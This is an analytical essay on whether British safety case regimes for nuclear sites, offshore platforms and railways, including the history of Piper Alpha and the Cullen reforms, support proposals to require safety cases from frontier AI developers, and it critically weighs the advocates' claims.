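# Nuclear, offshore and rail safety case regimes as models for regulating frontier AI

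## What is a safety case, and how did British law come to require them?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British law has required companies that run nuclear sites, offshore oil and gas platforms and (for a period from 1994) railways to write safety cases and submit them for examination. Laws of this kind are called safety case regimes. Several researchers, officials and AI companies now want developers of the most capable AI models to write safety cases too, either voluntarily or under regulation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, sets out one of the fuller versions of this proposal.

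Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of private companies build them. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues described models that could already help with cyber-attacks, and warned that later ones might help people make biological weapons or prove hard to control. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies know far more about their models than any government does. At that time they largely judged for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. Four of them had published a safety framework, a company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, and sixteen had promised one. People still disagree about how far the law should take over that judgement, and in what form.

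### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. To illustrate these parts, suppose that 80 people live on an oil platform with a gas compressor a short walk from their sleeping quarters.

The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. Here it covers this platform with its present equipment, gas up to a stated pressure and no more than 80 people on board. The objectives state what must be true for the platform to be safe enough. In this case, the operator must have cut the risk of death from a gas explosion to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as British law requires. The arguments connect the objective to the facts. Leaks are unlikely because the pipework is sound; if gas does escape, detectors trigger valves that shut off the supply; if the gas ignites anyway, a fire wall protects the quarters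 until everyone has reached the lifeboats. The evidence consists of inspection records for the pipes, test results for the detectors and valves, a fire rating for the wall and timings from evacuation drills.

A one-hour fire rating matters only if drills show that 80 people can leave within the hour, and the operator has to make that connection in the argument. If the operator then brings in 40 extra workers for repairs, the drills no longer match the number on board, so the platform is outside the scope of its safety case and the operator has to work through the argument again.

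A safety case differs from a file of test reports in two further ways. Its claims are about outcomes, such as "the valves will close in time", so "we tested the valves by the best available method" is not enough. The reader also starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the author must show otherwise. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer or operator usually writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever must decide whether to build, open or buy the system. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

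### Prescriptive rules, goal-setting law and permission

Prescriptive rules state the specific measures that a company must take. As the historian Sirrs (2015) points out in *Accidents and Apathy*, the Factories Act 1961 set minimum requirements for workplace temperature and ventilation but did not address whether a firm kept track of its own safety performance. Goal-setting law states the required result and leaves the method to the duty holder, the company or person legally responsible for controlling a risk. On the invented platform, a prescriptive rule might fix the thickness of the fire wall. A goal-setting rule would require the operator to protect the crew from fire, and the operator could choose a thicker wall, a longer distance or a different way of handling the gas.

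The goal need not be a number. Peter Wilkinson, who spent the 1990s regulating offshore oil and gas for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, observes in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that the duty to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable" is a goal expressed in words. He was replying to the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who had classed the duty to produce a safety case as a prescriptive requirement. Wilkinson concedes this in a narrow sense, because the law sets some rules about what the document must contain, but the duty holder makes its own arguments. He adds that working regimes normally combine goal-setting and prescriptive law, and that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, recommended this mixture.

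Permissioning is a separate requirement that an activity may not start or continue without the regulator's consent or acceptance. A British shopkeeper has broad safety duties from the first day of trading but can open without a safety regulator's approval. A company that wants to run a nuclear site must first have its safety case assessed by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which then decides whether to issue a licence, according to the Institute for Government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation*. Goal-setting law can therefore exist without safety cases or permissioning, and a government that adopted only the goals would leave out much of the nuclear and offshore regimes.

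### Windscale and the licensing of nuclear sites, 1957–1965

Britain introduced safety case regimes one sector at a time, starting with nuclear power. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, and released radioactivity. The website History of Occupational Safety and Health calls it the UK's worst nuclear accident and traces the present system of control to it. Parliament responded with the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*, which introduced licences for nuclear sites and dealt with liability for radiation damage and the financial cover for it. A new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate assessed the risks and issued the licences. On 5 August 1965 the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the legislation, and it remains the basis of licensing today. The licence and its conditions require the operator to keep a safety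 case.

The early licensing regime had a large gap. In 1972 it still did not cover sites run by government departments or by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that had been running Windscale when the reactor burned. Parliament had written the law for the commercial power stations that were then opening.

### What the Robens committee argued

In most other workplaces the law still consisted of detailed rules, and doubts about this approach were growing. Accidents at work killed around 1,000 people a year and injured about half a million. On 29 May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee to review the system. Its chairman, Lord Robens, was a former Labour minister who ran the National Coal Board. He was a contentious choice. Ashton's *Reflections on Robens* (2022) recounts how a coal-board spoil tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966 and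 killed 144 people, and how the tribunal that investigated was highly critical of Robens and the board.

According to Hansard (1972), the official record of debates, the government published the committee's report on 19 July 1972, when Maurice Macmillan, by then the employment secretary, presented it to the Commons. The report's influence spread well beyond Britain. For example, *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), a lawyer's letter to a Queensland parliamentary committee, enclosed the full text to support criminal penalties for employers who withhold wages.

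The committee complained first that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations governed safety at work, including 1903 rules on cutting files by hand and 1902 rules on making felt hats. Officials took five years on average to turn a draft factory regulation into law. Yet hospitals, schools and other kinds of workplace had no statutory protection. The Robens report gives an official estimate of five million unprotected workers, while Sirrs puts the figure at eight million.

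Enforcement was just as tangled, with seven inspectorates under five departments in England alone. At Dudgeons Wharf in London, a factory inspector asked his superior which of two sets of rules applied to the demolition of some old oil tanks. The question was still open two weeks later, when the site exploded. The committee used the episode to show how much effort went into deciding who was responsible for dealing with a hazard, but did not claim that the confusion had caused the explosion.

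The committee also doubted that more rules would prevent more accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of regulations. The inspectors thought more rules would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. This is reasonable evidence about falls and dropped objects, but we can learn very little from it about explosions or reactor fires, which are too rare to turn up in a six-month survey of building sites.

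The committee concluded that inspectors could never visit hundreds of thousands of workplaces often enough to keep them safe, and that people who thought of safety as a matter of government rules stopped attending to it themselves. It called this apathy and thought it the most important single reason for accidents. It held that primary responsibility lay "with those who create the risks and those who work with them". Because managers decide how work is organised, the committee thought the law should hold them accountable for the result and cover dangers that no official had foreseen.

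The committee proposed a short Act of general principles, with regulations confined as far as possible to objectives. Technical methods would go into codes and guidance that officials could revise quickly. The committee acknowledged that precise rules go out of date, while imprecise ones leave people unsure what to do. It pointed to the Asbestos Regulations 1969 as a way to deal with this. These required employers to keep asbestos dust below the level liable to endanger health, and the Factory Inspectorate published a separate technical note giving the figures it would use to interpret that requirement. Some lawyers objected that a statement of general duties would only repeat the common law. The committee answered that few people outside the legal profession knew it.

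### The 1974 Act and its critics

Parliament adopted the core of the scheme in July 1974. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the employer's responsibility to people outside the firm whom its activities may put at risk. This makes the Act relevant to disasters, since an accident at a chemical works can kill people outside it. Section 6 requires those who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work to ensure that it is safe when properly used and to carry out any testing needed to establish this. Employees have duties too, chiefly to take reasonable care of themselves and others.

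Each duty falls on whoever controls the source of the danger, whether or not a specific regulation exists. Two new bodies, the Health and Safety Commission and the HSE, took over from the scattered departments and inspectorates. Employers and trade unions had seats on the Commission.

Critics, whose objections Sirrs collects, have long said that the committee trusted industry too much. Patrick Kinnersly, writing at the time, called the supposed common interest of employers and workers in preventing accidents "a dangerous myth". The legal scholar Robert Baldwin later found the committee's view of rules and enforcement almost naively idealistic. Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that the model fails if any partner stops doing its share, for instance when budget cuts leave the HSE unable to enforce the law. Ashton defends the committee against the charge of blaming workers for their own injuries,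 rightly, since its report told employers to look first to their own attitudes. The complaint about enforcement is harder to dismiss because, according to Sirrs's research, which Ashton quotes, the committee quickly set aside the Trades Union Congress's call for more inspectors and heavier fines.

### Hazards too large for self-regulation, 1974–1994

Although its report is famous for the phrase "self-regulating system", the committee wanted direct controls, some of them licences, enforced by a special unit of experts, where an accident could endanger the public on a large scale. It noted that firms were storing explosive and flammable materials in quantities unknown a decade earlier, and thought it irresponsible to assume that improbable accidents would not happen.

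In June 1974, weeks before the Act passed, an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and killed 28 people. Wilkinson credits the disaster with spurring better regulation of major-hazard sites. The main rules, the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, came a decade later and also owed a good deal to a European directive. They required operators of the most dangerous onshore sites to send the HSE a written "safety report", but operators did not have to wait for the HSE to formally accept it. *Safety cases*, a separate paper by Wilkinson, treats safety reports and safety cases as one family and notes that the nuclear field had used the idea long before it spread.

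Safety cases became a legal requirement offshore after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988. Following Lord Cullen's inquiry, the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required a safety case for every installation in British waters, and this time the operator needed the HSE's acceptance. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 extended the requirement to the railways as the government broke up British Rail, the state operator, and many companies had to work safely alongside one another on a network that a single company had run.

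## What do advocates of AI safety cases say these industries prove?

Writers who want AI developers to produce safety cases usually mention that other dangerous industries already do so. They draw several conclusions from this, often within one paragraph, and each needs different evidence. Some claim only that many industries use safety cases. Others add that safety cases replaced detailed rules that had failed, or that they make the company that knows most about the danger responsible for proving safety. Advocates claim very little about whether safety cases made those industries safer, which is what a government choosing how to regulate AI would most want to know.

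### What each text borrows

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, cover the history in one sentence, noting that six industries in the UK use safety cases. Otherwise, they borrow methods. They base a six-step procedure on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique for listing how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They also take a grid from civil aviation that sets five levels of likelihood against five levels of severity, so that the most severe outcomes must be the least likely. They advise AI regulators to publish guidance on how they will judge safety cases, as ONR does in its Safety Assessment Principles.

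They also borrow a warning from Leveson, who observed that a safety case can omit an important danger without the reviewer noticing. Charles Haddon-Cave had a similar worry after reviewing the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. Clymer and colleagues therefore want an independent team to write a "risk case" on what could go wrong, for the regulator to read beside the developer's safety case. A regulator could adopt any of these tools on its merits, whether or not safety cases had reduced accidents in the six industries.

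The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In 2024 its researcher Geoffrey Irving set out its plans for safety cases. He took his definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence applies to the equipment it buys. Buhl and colleagues cite the same standard and note that the ministry requires a safety case for every equipment purchase. The definition AI researchers commonly use therefore comes from a customer that can refuse to buy, rather than a regulator that can shut a site. Irving did not claim that safety cases had made any industry safer. He stressed that AI is different because there is little established theory or practice, researchers disagree widely about the severe risks, and every method of controlling very capable models depends on open scientific questions.

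Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) build on the institute's work in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*. They argue that safety cases can help to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made around a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post introducing that paper, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe safety cases as a widely used technique and expect AI companies to use them mostly for internal decisions for now. In their outline, the case's author sends it to a red team, which looks for faults and either returns it or passes it to the decision-maker. The British regimes have an outside regulator with legal powers, so their record is only limited evidence about reviews that companies run themselves.

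Buhl and colleagues write in a 2024 paper that safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had meant following specific rules for a product's design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases offered an alternative. They also draw what they call a core lesson from failures in other industries, that safety cases need a capable body to review them, because errors and confirmation bias otherwise creep in.

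*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues in safety engineering at the University of York, describes safety cases as an accepted method for six decades, most notably in nuclear power, defence and the car industry. They argue that the regulator sets goals and the companies that build and run a system are best placed to work out how to meet them, especially where technology changes quickly and written standards would lag behind. The newest sector on their list is high-rise housing, where safety cases followed the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people.

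The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by many governments, appears to endorse the same view, but it should not count as separate support for it. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the report relies on papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues to define safety cases, and it cites the first paper's proposal for risk cases.

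### How widely do industries use safety cases?

British nuclear sites and offshore platforms are sound examples of industries where safety cases are already common. Aviation is a weaker one, though Buhl and colleagues name it in their first lines. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, a paper for air accident investigators, observes that regulators have not yet widely required safety cases in aviation, although some operators have adopted them voluntarily. The aerospace works that Buhl and colleagues cite include a NASA handbook and a study of space shuttle software, which are not closely related to airline regulation.

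Companies also use safety cases under quite different arrangements. An offshore operator writes one because the law forbids it to operate without one. A defence contractor writes one because its customer asks for one. Waymo, the self-driving car company, has published its own approach to making the case for safety. All three examples show that engineers find the format workable, but only the offshore one bears directly on whether the state should demand safety cases from AI developers.

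Buhl and colleagues state that regulators of nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemical installations, and railways must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. This describes nuclear site licensing fairly well.

The current offshore regulations date from 2015 and implement a European directive that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The regulator must accept an operator's safety case before the operator may run an installation, but a separate authority grants the licences to explore for and produce oil and gas. The operator can start building without an accepted safety case, but it must notify the regulator at the design stage and take account of any comments.

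The statement is wrong about onshore chemical plants. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, operators of the most hazardous sites send a safety report to the HSE and the environmental regulator, which act together. The regulators examine the report, tell the operator their conclusions, and must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. As under the 1984 rules, they do not formally approve the report, and no operating licence depends on it. The 2000 railway regulations that Buhl and colleagues cite went out of force in 2006, when Britain stopped requiring railway safety cases.

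A call for "safety cases, as in other industries" could mean full nuclear licensing or something much lighter. If a government copied the onshore chemical regime, developers would file a document, and officials would read it and step in if they found serious faults, but developers would not need their approval. Buhl and colleagues describe an even lighter option, in which developers would submit safety cases but the regulator could not penalise them or restrict a release.

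### Two stories about where safety cases came from

Habli and colleagues date the first safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and describe them as part of a move from checking compliance to setting goals. They say the approach then spread to offshore oil after Piper Alpha and to railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, also say safety cases were formally introduced in 1965. Zotov starts his history with Piper Alpha, though he credits the Robens report of 1972 with the idea that an operator should have to make a case for the safety of its system. Buhl and colleagues name no founding event, but their list of accidents starts in the 1960s, after Windscale.

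The 1965 date for nuclear is right in that operators were writing safety cases long before 1988, but it is less useful as evidence that safety cases replaced rules that had failed. The 1965 Act only consolidated the 1959 licensing system, which did not replace a detailed rulebook for commercial nuclear stations because Britain's first ones had yet to open. The move from rules to goals that Habli and colleagues date to 1965 fits the Robens committee and the 1974 Act much better.

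Offshore oil best fits the claim that safety cases were adopted because prescriptive rules had failed. Thompson and Taylor report that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha made 106 recommendations, the first of which was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. But Cullen wanted a mixture of goals and prescriptive rules, so even here it is too strong to say that safety cases replaced rules.

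The lesson for AI depends on which account of the origin of safety cases is used. In the Piper Alpha account, a government learns from a catastrophe that its rulebook does not work. In the nuclear account, a government licenses a new and poorly understood technology early, while there are only a few operators. Frontier AI has no long-standing rulebook, so it resembles nuclear power around 1960 more closely than it does the North Sea in 1988. The advocates' own plans also partly reverse the Piper Alpha account, because they move toward fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could learn good practice from safety cases and then turn it into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn guidelines into hard standards wherever they can, which Feakins and colleagues think would defeat the purpose of a flexible, goal-setting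 system.

### Putting the burden on those who know most

Buhl and colleagues (2024) and Habli and colleagues argue that companies should carry the burden of showing that their systems are safe because they know those systems best. This argument does not depend on the history of other industries. Buhl and colleagues list conditions under which safety cases work better than specific rules: experts cannot yet say which precise measures would work, rules are slow to change, companies know far more than the regulator, the activity is very dangerous, and the law would cover only a few firms, which can afford the cost. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI. They are less sure about the level of danger, on which experts disagree, but think it is hard to rule out that future systems will pose a high risk.

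A company that knows more than its regulator can also more easily mislead it, or persuade it of something that both believe but neither has checked. Buhl and colleagues recognise much of this. They note that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the regulator is doing its job. Weak cases may pass because the review depends on judgement. A regulator that never has to work out what good practice looks like may lean on industry and fail to build expertise. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments may have to pay reviewers more than public bodies usually do.

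If experts cannot say which measures would make a model safe, officials will struggle to write rules, but developers will struggle just as much to write a convincing safety case. The AISI researchers write in their post that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, and that researchers have not settled how to word the main claim or how far to trust tests of what a model can do. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer that cannot make an adequate case for a sufficiently dangerous system should not deploy it. That position is coherent, but it works only if someone has the power to enforce it.

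### What the advocates concede about results

None of these texts offers evidence that safety cases made an industry safer. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. They add that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, and that safety cases are recognised best practice in the UK. They also report the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are very difficult to write and review. Habli and colleagues write of "the potential to offer significant benefits" but accept that robust evidence is lacking. In their view, organisations adopt safety cases because the idea looks sound, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works.

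Both sides of this question cite some of the same publications. Clymer and colleagues took their figure of six industries from a 2016 review by Mark Sujan and others, and Habli and colleagues, who include Sujan, cite that review when they say that adoption has outpaced evidence. Buhl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues for practitioners' good opinion of safety cases, while Habli and colleagues list it among the works that point to the lack of evidence. These citations are compatible, because people who write and review safety cases may well find them useful without knowing whether they save lives. Practitioners' opinion is some evidence that the exercise turns up faults, but much weaker evidence that fewer people die, since most practitioners will never see a major accident on a system they worked on. Practitioners also disagree about the value of safety cases. Thompson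 and Taylor, two consultants at a firm in Aberdeen, asked in the title of a conference paper whether safety cases were past their sell-by date.

A more striking claim sometimes made for safety cases is that offshore fatality rates fell by 90% between 1988 and 2018. The claim does not appear in any of the advocates' texts discussed here, and no original source for it has been found. Even if the figure were right, 1988 would be a poor baseline, because the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people that year. If the workforce stayed the same size, any later year with 16 deaths or fewer would show a fall of at least 90%, regardless of any change in the law. A fair test would start from the ordinary years before the disaster and would also track warning signs such as hydrocarbon releases, which happen often enough to measure.

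### From "others use them" to "AI should use them"

According to Feakins and colleagues, the papers by Buhl and by Clymer argue that developers should use safety cases for frontier AI because safety-critical industries have used them and offer useful techniques that people can carry over. Feakins and colleagues add that the second reason no longer supports the conclusion if AI researchers carry over none of the actual techniques. They raise this because they think AI researchers have kept the name and basic idea of safety cases but departed from much of the established practice.

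This is a fair account of how both papers open, but it is less fair to the rest of Buhl's paper, which makes a separate argument based on conditions in the AI industry. Still, Buhl and colleagues rely partly on studies from other industries for the benefits of a safety case they list, such as exposing gaps in reasoning and helping people pin down their disagreements, so the record in those industries matters to that argument too.

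The first step, about use, holds for a handful of mostly British industries, subject to the qualifications above about aviation and railways. The step about transfer is much less secure. A nuclear site or an oil platform stays where it is, and its safety case can fix the equipment and the number of people there. Buhl and colleagues point out that companies release frontier models for open-ended use by very many people, and that nobody can work through every way something might go wrong. They suggest that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

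Writing about AI often draws comparisons with nuclear technology, but few of them concern safety regulation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and policy reports and found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She sorts them into four areas. Three deal mainly with the invention of the bomb, strategy between states, and international agreements and agencies. The fourth, which she describes as relatively new, is safety regulation within a country, and she cites seven works in discussing it. These works look mostly at power stations and other high-risk sectors, and they use American agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for oversight. She does not discuss British site licensing.

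Hatz defends the comparison against the usual complaint that AI and nuclear technology are too different. She argues that authors can borrow concepts, learn what will not work, or use past proposals to widen the range of options without a close resemblance. But she accepts that direct copying does need close similarity, and advocates of safety case regimes are proposing to copy an institution. She also describes the work on domestic regulation as optimistic because it suggests governments can build on "proven frameworks". The concessions by Buhl and by Habli cast doubt on whether safety cases are proven.

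An industry's use of a technique is a reason for others to adopt it only if the technique worked there. Feakins and colleagues' paraphrase of the two papers says that industries have used safety cases "successfully", but the step-by-step version omits the word, and neither Buhl nor Clymer demonstrates the success. The condition that Feakins and colleagues add does not establish that safety cases worked, because a faithful copy will be no better than the original. An advocate could fill the gap by showing that the British regimes reduced risk, or could drop the appeal to history and defend safety cases on the basis of conditions in the AI industry. The second defence would make them a reasonable experiment but not a tested method.

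### The claims to test

The table lists the claims that need checking against each industry's law and record, and the evidence that would count for or against each claim.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Many safety-critical industries use safety cases | Clymer and colleagues; Buhl and colleagues; AISI's researchers; Habli and colleagues | Which laws require them now, and which have dropped them |
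| They replaced rules that had failed | Buhl and colleagues; Habli and colleagues | The law in force before each disaster, and how many detailed rules survived the change |
| They put the burden on those who know most | Buhl and colleagues; Habli and colleagues | Whether operators used their knowledge to find hazards, and whether regulators could challenge them |
| A regulator must approve the case before granting a licence | Buhl and colleagues | The powers of each regulator, and how often it refuses or delays |
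| Safety cases need a capable reviewer | Buhl and colleagues | The staffing and expertise of ONR and the HSE, and cases where a review missed a fault |
| Safety cases made industries safer | None outright; Buhl and colleagues report practitioners' favourable opinion | Accident and near-miss data from before and after, compared with countries that kept other systems |
| Techniques from these industries carry over to AI | Implicit in Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues, according to Feakins and colleagues | Whether a developer can define the setting, measure the risk and show that safeguards hold |

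## What changed offshore after the Piper Alpha disaster?

Before the Piper Alpha disaster, the British government regulated offshore safety mainly by writing detailed rules and sending inspectors to check that companies followed them. By the end of 1995, it had introduced safety cases, moved offshore safety to a different regulator and hired many more inspectors. Because these changes came close together, anyone who credits safety cases with later improvements has to separate their effect from that of the other changes.

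### The accident of 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, Occidental was allowed to raise production on condition that it exported the platform's gas instead of burning it off. On the night of the accident, condensate (a light liquid that separates from natural gas) leaked in the module that compressed the gas. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the resulting explosion cut the main power supply and disabled the control room.

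A large oil fire then took hold in the next module, and thick black smoke covered the living quarters. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, after 20 minutes the fire burned through a riser, a pipe that connected the platform to a gas pipeline from the neighbouring Tartan platform. The escaping gas became a huge jet of flame. *Process Safety*, published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the amount of fuel in the three high-pressure pipelines that ran to Piper Alpha.

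Most of the crew were trapped in the quarters, and smoke cut them off from the lifeboats. Most survivors climbed down knotted ropes or jumped into the sea. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two men from a rescue boat, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. Smoke killed 109 of the 167, while 13 drowned and 11 died of burns or other injuries, according to Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha what have we learned*. Lord Cullen concluded that fewer people might have died in the quarters if someone had told them to get out any way they could.

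### What the Cullen inquiry found

The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's report to the Commons on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the accident to poor communication and weak management control at Occidental. Senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and the company had not properly prepared its workers or platform managers for a major emergency. The company had already had a warning when its permit-to-work system, which should tell each shift what work is under way and which equipment is out of use, broke down in an earlier accident that led to a prosecution and a fine.

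Before the disaster, the Department of Energy was responsible for offshore safety. It enforced regulations made under a 1971 Act, which Parliament had passed after the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed (Barrell, 1992, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*). *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) described the old system as one rigid set of rules for every installation. Inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. Cullen's main objection was that the system focused too little on checking how Occidental managed safety.

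MPs disagreed about how badly the inspectors had done. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that the department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations when the platform burned, and quoted Cullen's description of inspectors as "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham did not address the figure directly, but replied that the department now had 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980. He later said that Cullen had not questioned the inspection system on its own terms. If Dobson's figure is right, Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against prescriptive rules than it first appears, because the state had barely tried to enforce them.

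The government had passed up an earlier chance to change the system. In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne examined offshore safety, and its majority thought that, on balance, the Department of Energy should remain responsible for it. The government agreed. Dobson pointed out that the committee had also called for goal-setting law and a single responsible agency, and that according to Cullen almost nothing had come of this by 1988. The department was also concerned with oil output, but Wakeham said Cullen had found no evidence that it put production ahead of safety.

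### The 106 recommendations as a package

Cullen's recommendations beyond the safety case itself show how much else he thought it needed around it. He wanted:

- one offshore safety regulator, within HSE, with its own specialist inspectors;
- a safety management system in every company, meaning a stated set of objectives, standards and checks, which the company would audit and the regulator would review;
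- better protection against fire and explosion, a refuge where the crew could shelter, and safe means of evacuation, escape and rescue;
- a larger part for the workforce in safety;
- new regulations that would mostly set goals but keep some detailed prescriptive rules.

The government accepted all 106 recommendations. HSE's Offshore Safety Division, which Barrell headed, opened in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and planned to reach about 400. The government promised to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. In March 1992 Parliament made it unfair to dismiss an offshore worker for acting as a safety representative.

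In 1989, before it required safety cases, the government issued fixed rules on emergency shutdown valves for pipelines, through the Department of Energy, because gas had fed the fire. After the safety case regulations, it made others on management, fire, explosion and emergency response, and the design of installations and wells. These also mostly set goals, but they applied minimum standards to every installation, whatever its operator argued.

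Some companies disliked this. Barrell reports that some people wanted no minimum standards, with everything negotiable case by case. He replied that Cullen had wanted tough standards for acceptance. In a survey for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the possible drawback managers raised most often was a return to prescription, and one thought the supporting regulations would dilute the power of the safety case. A government that adopted only the safety case from Cullen's report would not have the regime he proposed.

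### What an operator had to show

The 1992 regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. In its safety case, the operator of a fixed platform or the owner of a mobile rig had to demonstrate four things:

1. The company's management system was good enough to ensure compliance with safety law.
2. The company had adequate arrangements for auditing that system, by people independent of the managers in charge.
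3. It had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a fire, an explosion or serious damage to the structure, and had evaluated the risks.
4. It had reduced the risks to people to the lowest level reasonably practicable, or would do so.

The words "or would do so" allowed HSE to accept a case that relied partly on future work. For certain risks the operator also had to provide "suitable and sufficient" quantitative risk assessment, a calculation of how likely accidents are and how many people they might kill. That phrase left the amount of calculation to the operator, and some took it to mean none, according to *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, a 1994 article by Hudson, an HSE official.

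The safety case also had to cover the refuge where people would shelter until they could leave. Hudson describes early cases in which the operator's own analysis showed that smoke or fire was too likely to make the refuge unusable. Some operators tried to justify this risk by pointing to breathing apparatus. HSE expected them to combine measures such as better fire protection, less oil and gas held in the equipment, and fewer people on board during dangerous work.

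### How HSE assessed and accepted a case

HSE first checked that a submission contained enough information to assess. Specialists working under a case manager then examined their own subjects in detail. They usually discussed any problems with the company, and sent a formal "issue note" if that did not settle the matter. A Level 1 note raised a problem that the company had to resolve before HSE could accept the case, and a Level 2 note raised one that might prevent acceptance. HSE promised not to reject any case before the company had a chance to respond.

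The case manager then recommended a decision to senior officials. HSE told the company and the workforce's representatives the result in writing, and the company could ask HSE's governing body to review a refusal.

Some in the industry thought formal acceptance of safety cases was unnecessary, since operators of hazardous onshore sites only had to submit a report. Barrell replied that the onshore report provided information, whereas the offshore safety case had to demonstrate that operations were safe, and it made no sense to require a demonstration without judging it. He added that offshore workers need the extra assurance because they are isolated and unusually exposed if an accident escalates.

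Operators remained responsible for safety after HSE accepted their safety cases. They still had to show that they had taken all reasonably practicable measures, and breaking the commitments in an accepted case became an offence. An accepted case could still contain errors. Hudson describes one that relied on the platform's original drawings to show that the force of an explosion could escape, although the operator had since installed equipment that cast doubt on that conclusion. HSE found this sort of error through inspections after acceptance.

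### 225 cases and no refusals

Existing installations could keep working until 30 November 1995 while HSE assessed their safety cases. By that date HSE had accepted 225 cases and refused none, according to Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Baily, who worked on the assessments at HSE, says HSE accepted many of the cases only after the operator committed to a major programme of improvements.

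HSE's interim evaluation describes changes that its assessors obtained. The owner of one floating production platform replaced six mooring lines, and the operator of a fixed platform brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year. Individual changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risks to people were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. The figure of no refusals therefore leaves out at least one installation that could not pass.

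By the end of March 1995 HSE had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes. In a small sample, about 10% of notes led to tangible safety improvements, while the rest produced only clarifications or extra information. HSE argues that the larger effect came earlier, because companies that knew experts would read their cases looked harder for faults before submitting them. This is plausible, and one manager said the regulations had forced his company "to go back to first principles", but HSE admits that the effect is hard to measure.

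The timetable gives more reason for doubt. In the first 22 months HSE accepted 89 cases for existing installations, against a plan to finish assessing 118. It then accepted the other 136 in eight months. Many of these may have needed only a last point settled, and HSE had learned from 64 early cases chosen to teach HSE and operators what to expect. But HSE had two reasons to accept promises of later improvements. It used the number of acceptances as a principal measure of whether the regime was working, and a large backlog in December 1995 would have meant shutting down much of the industry. Baily says operators did not have time to finish all the improvements before the deadline.

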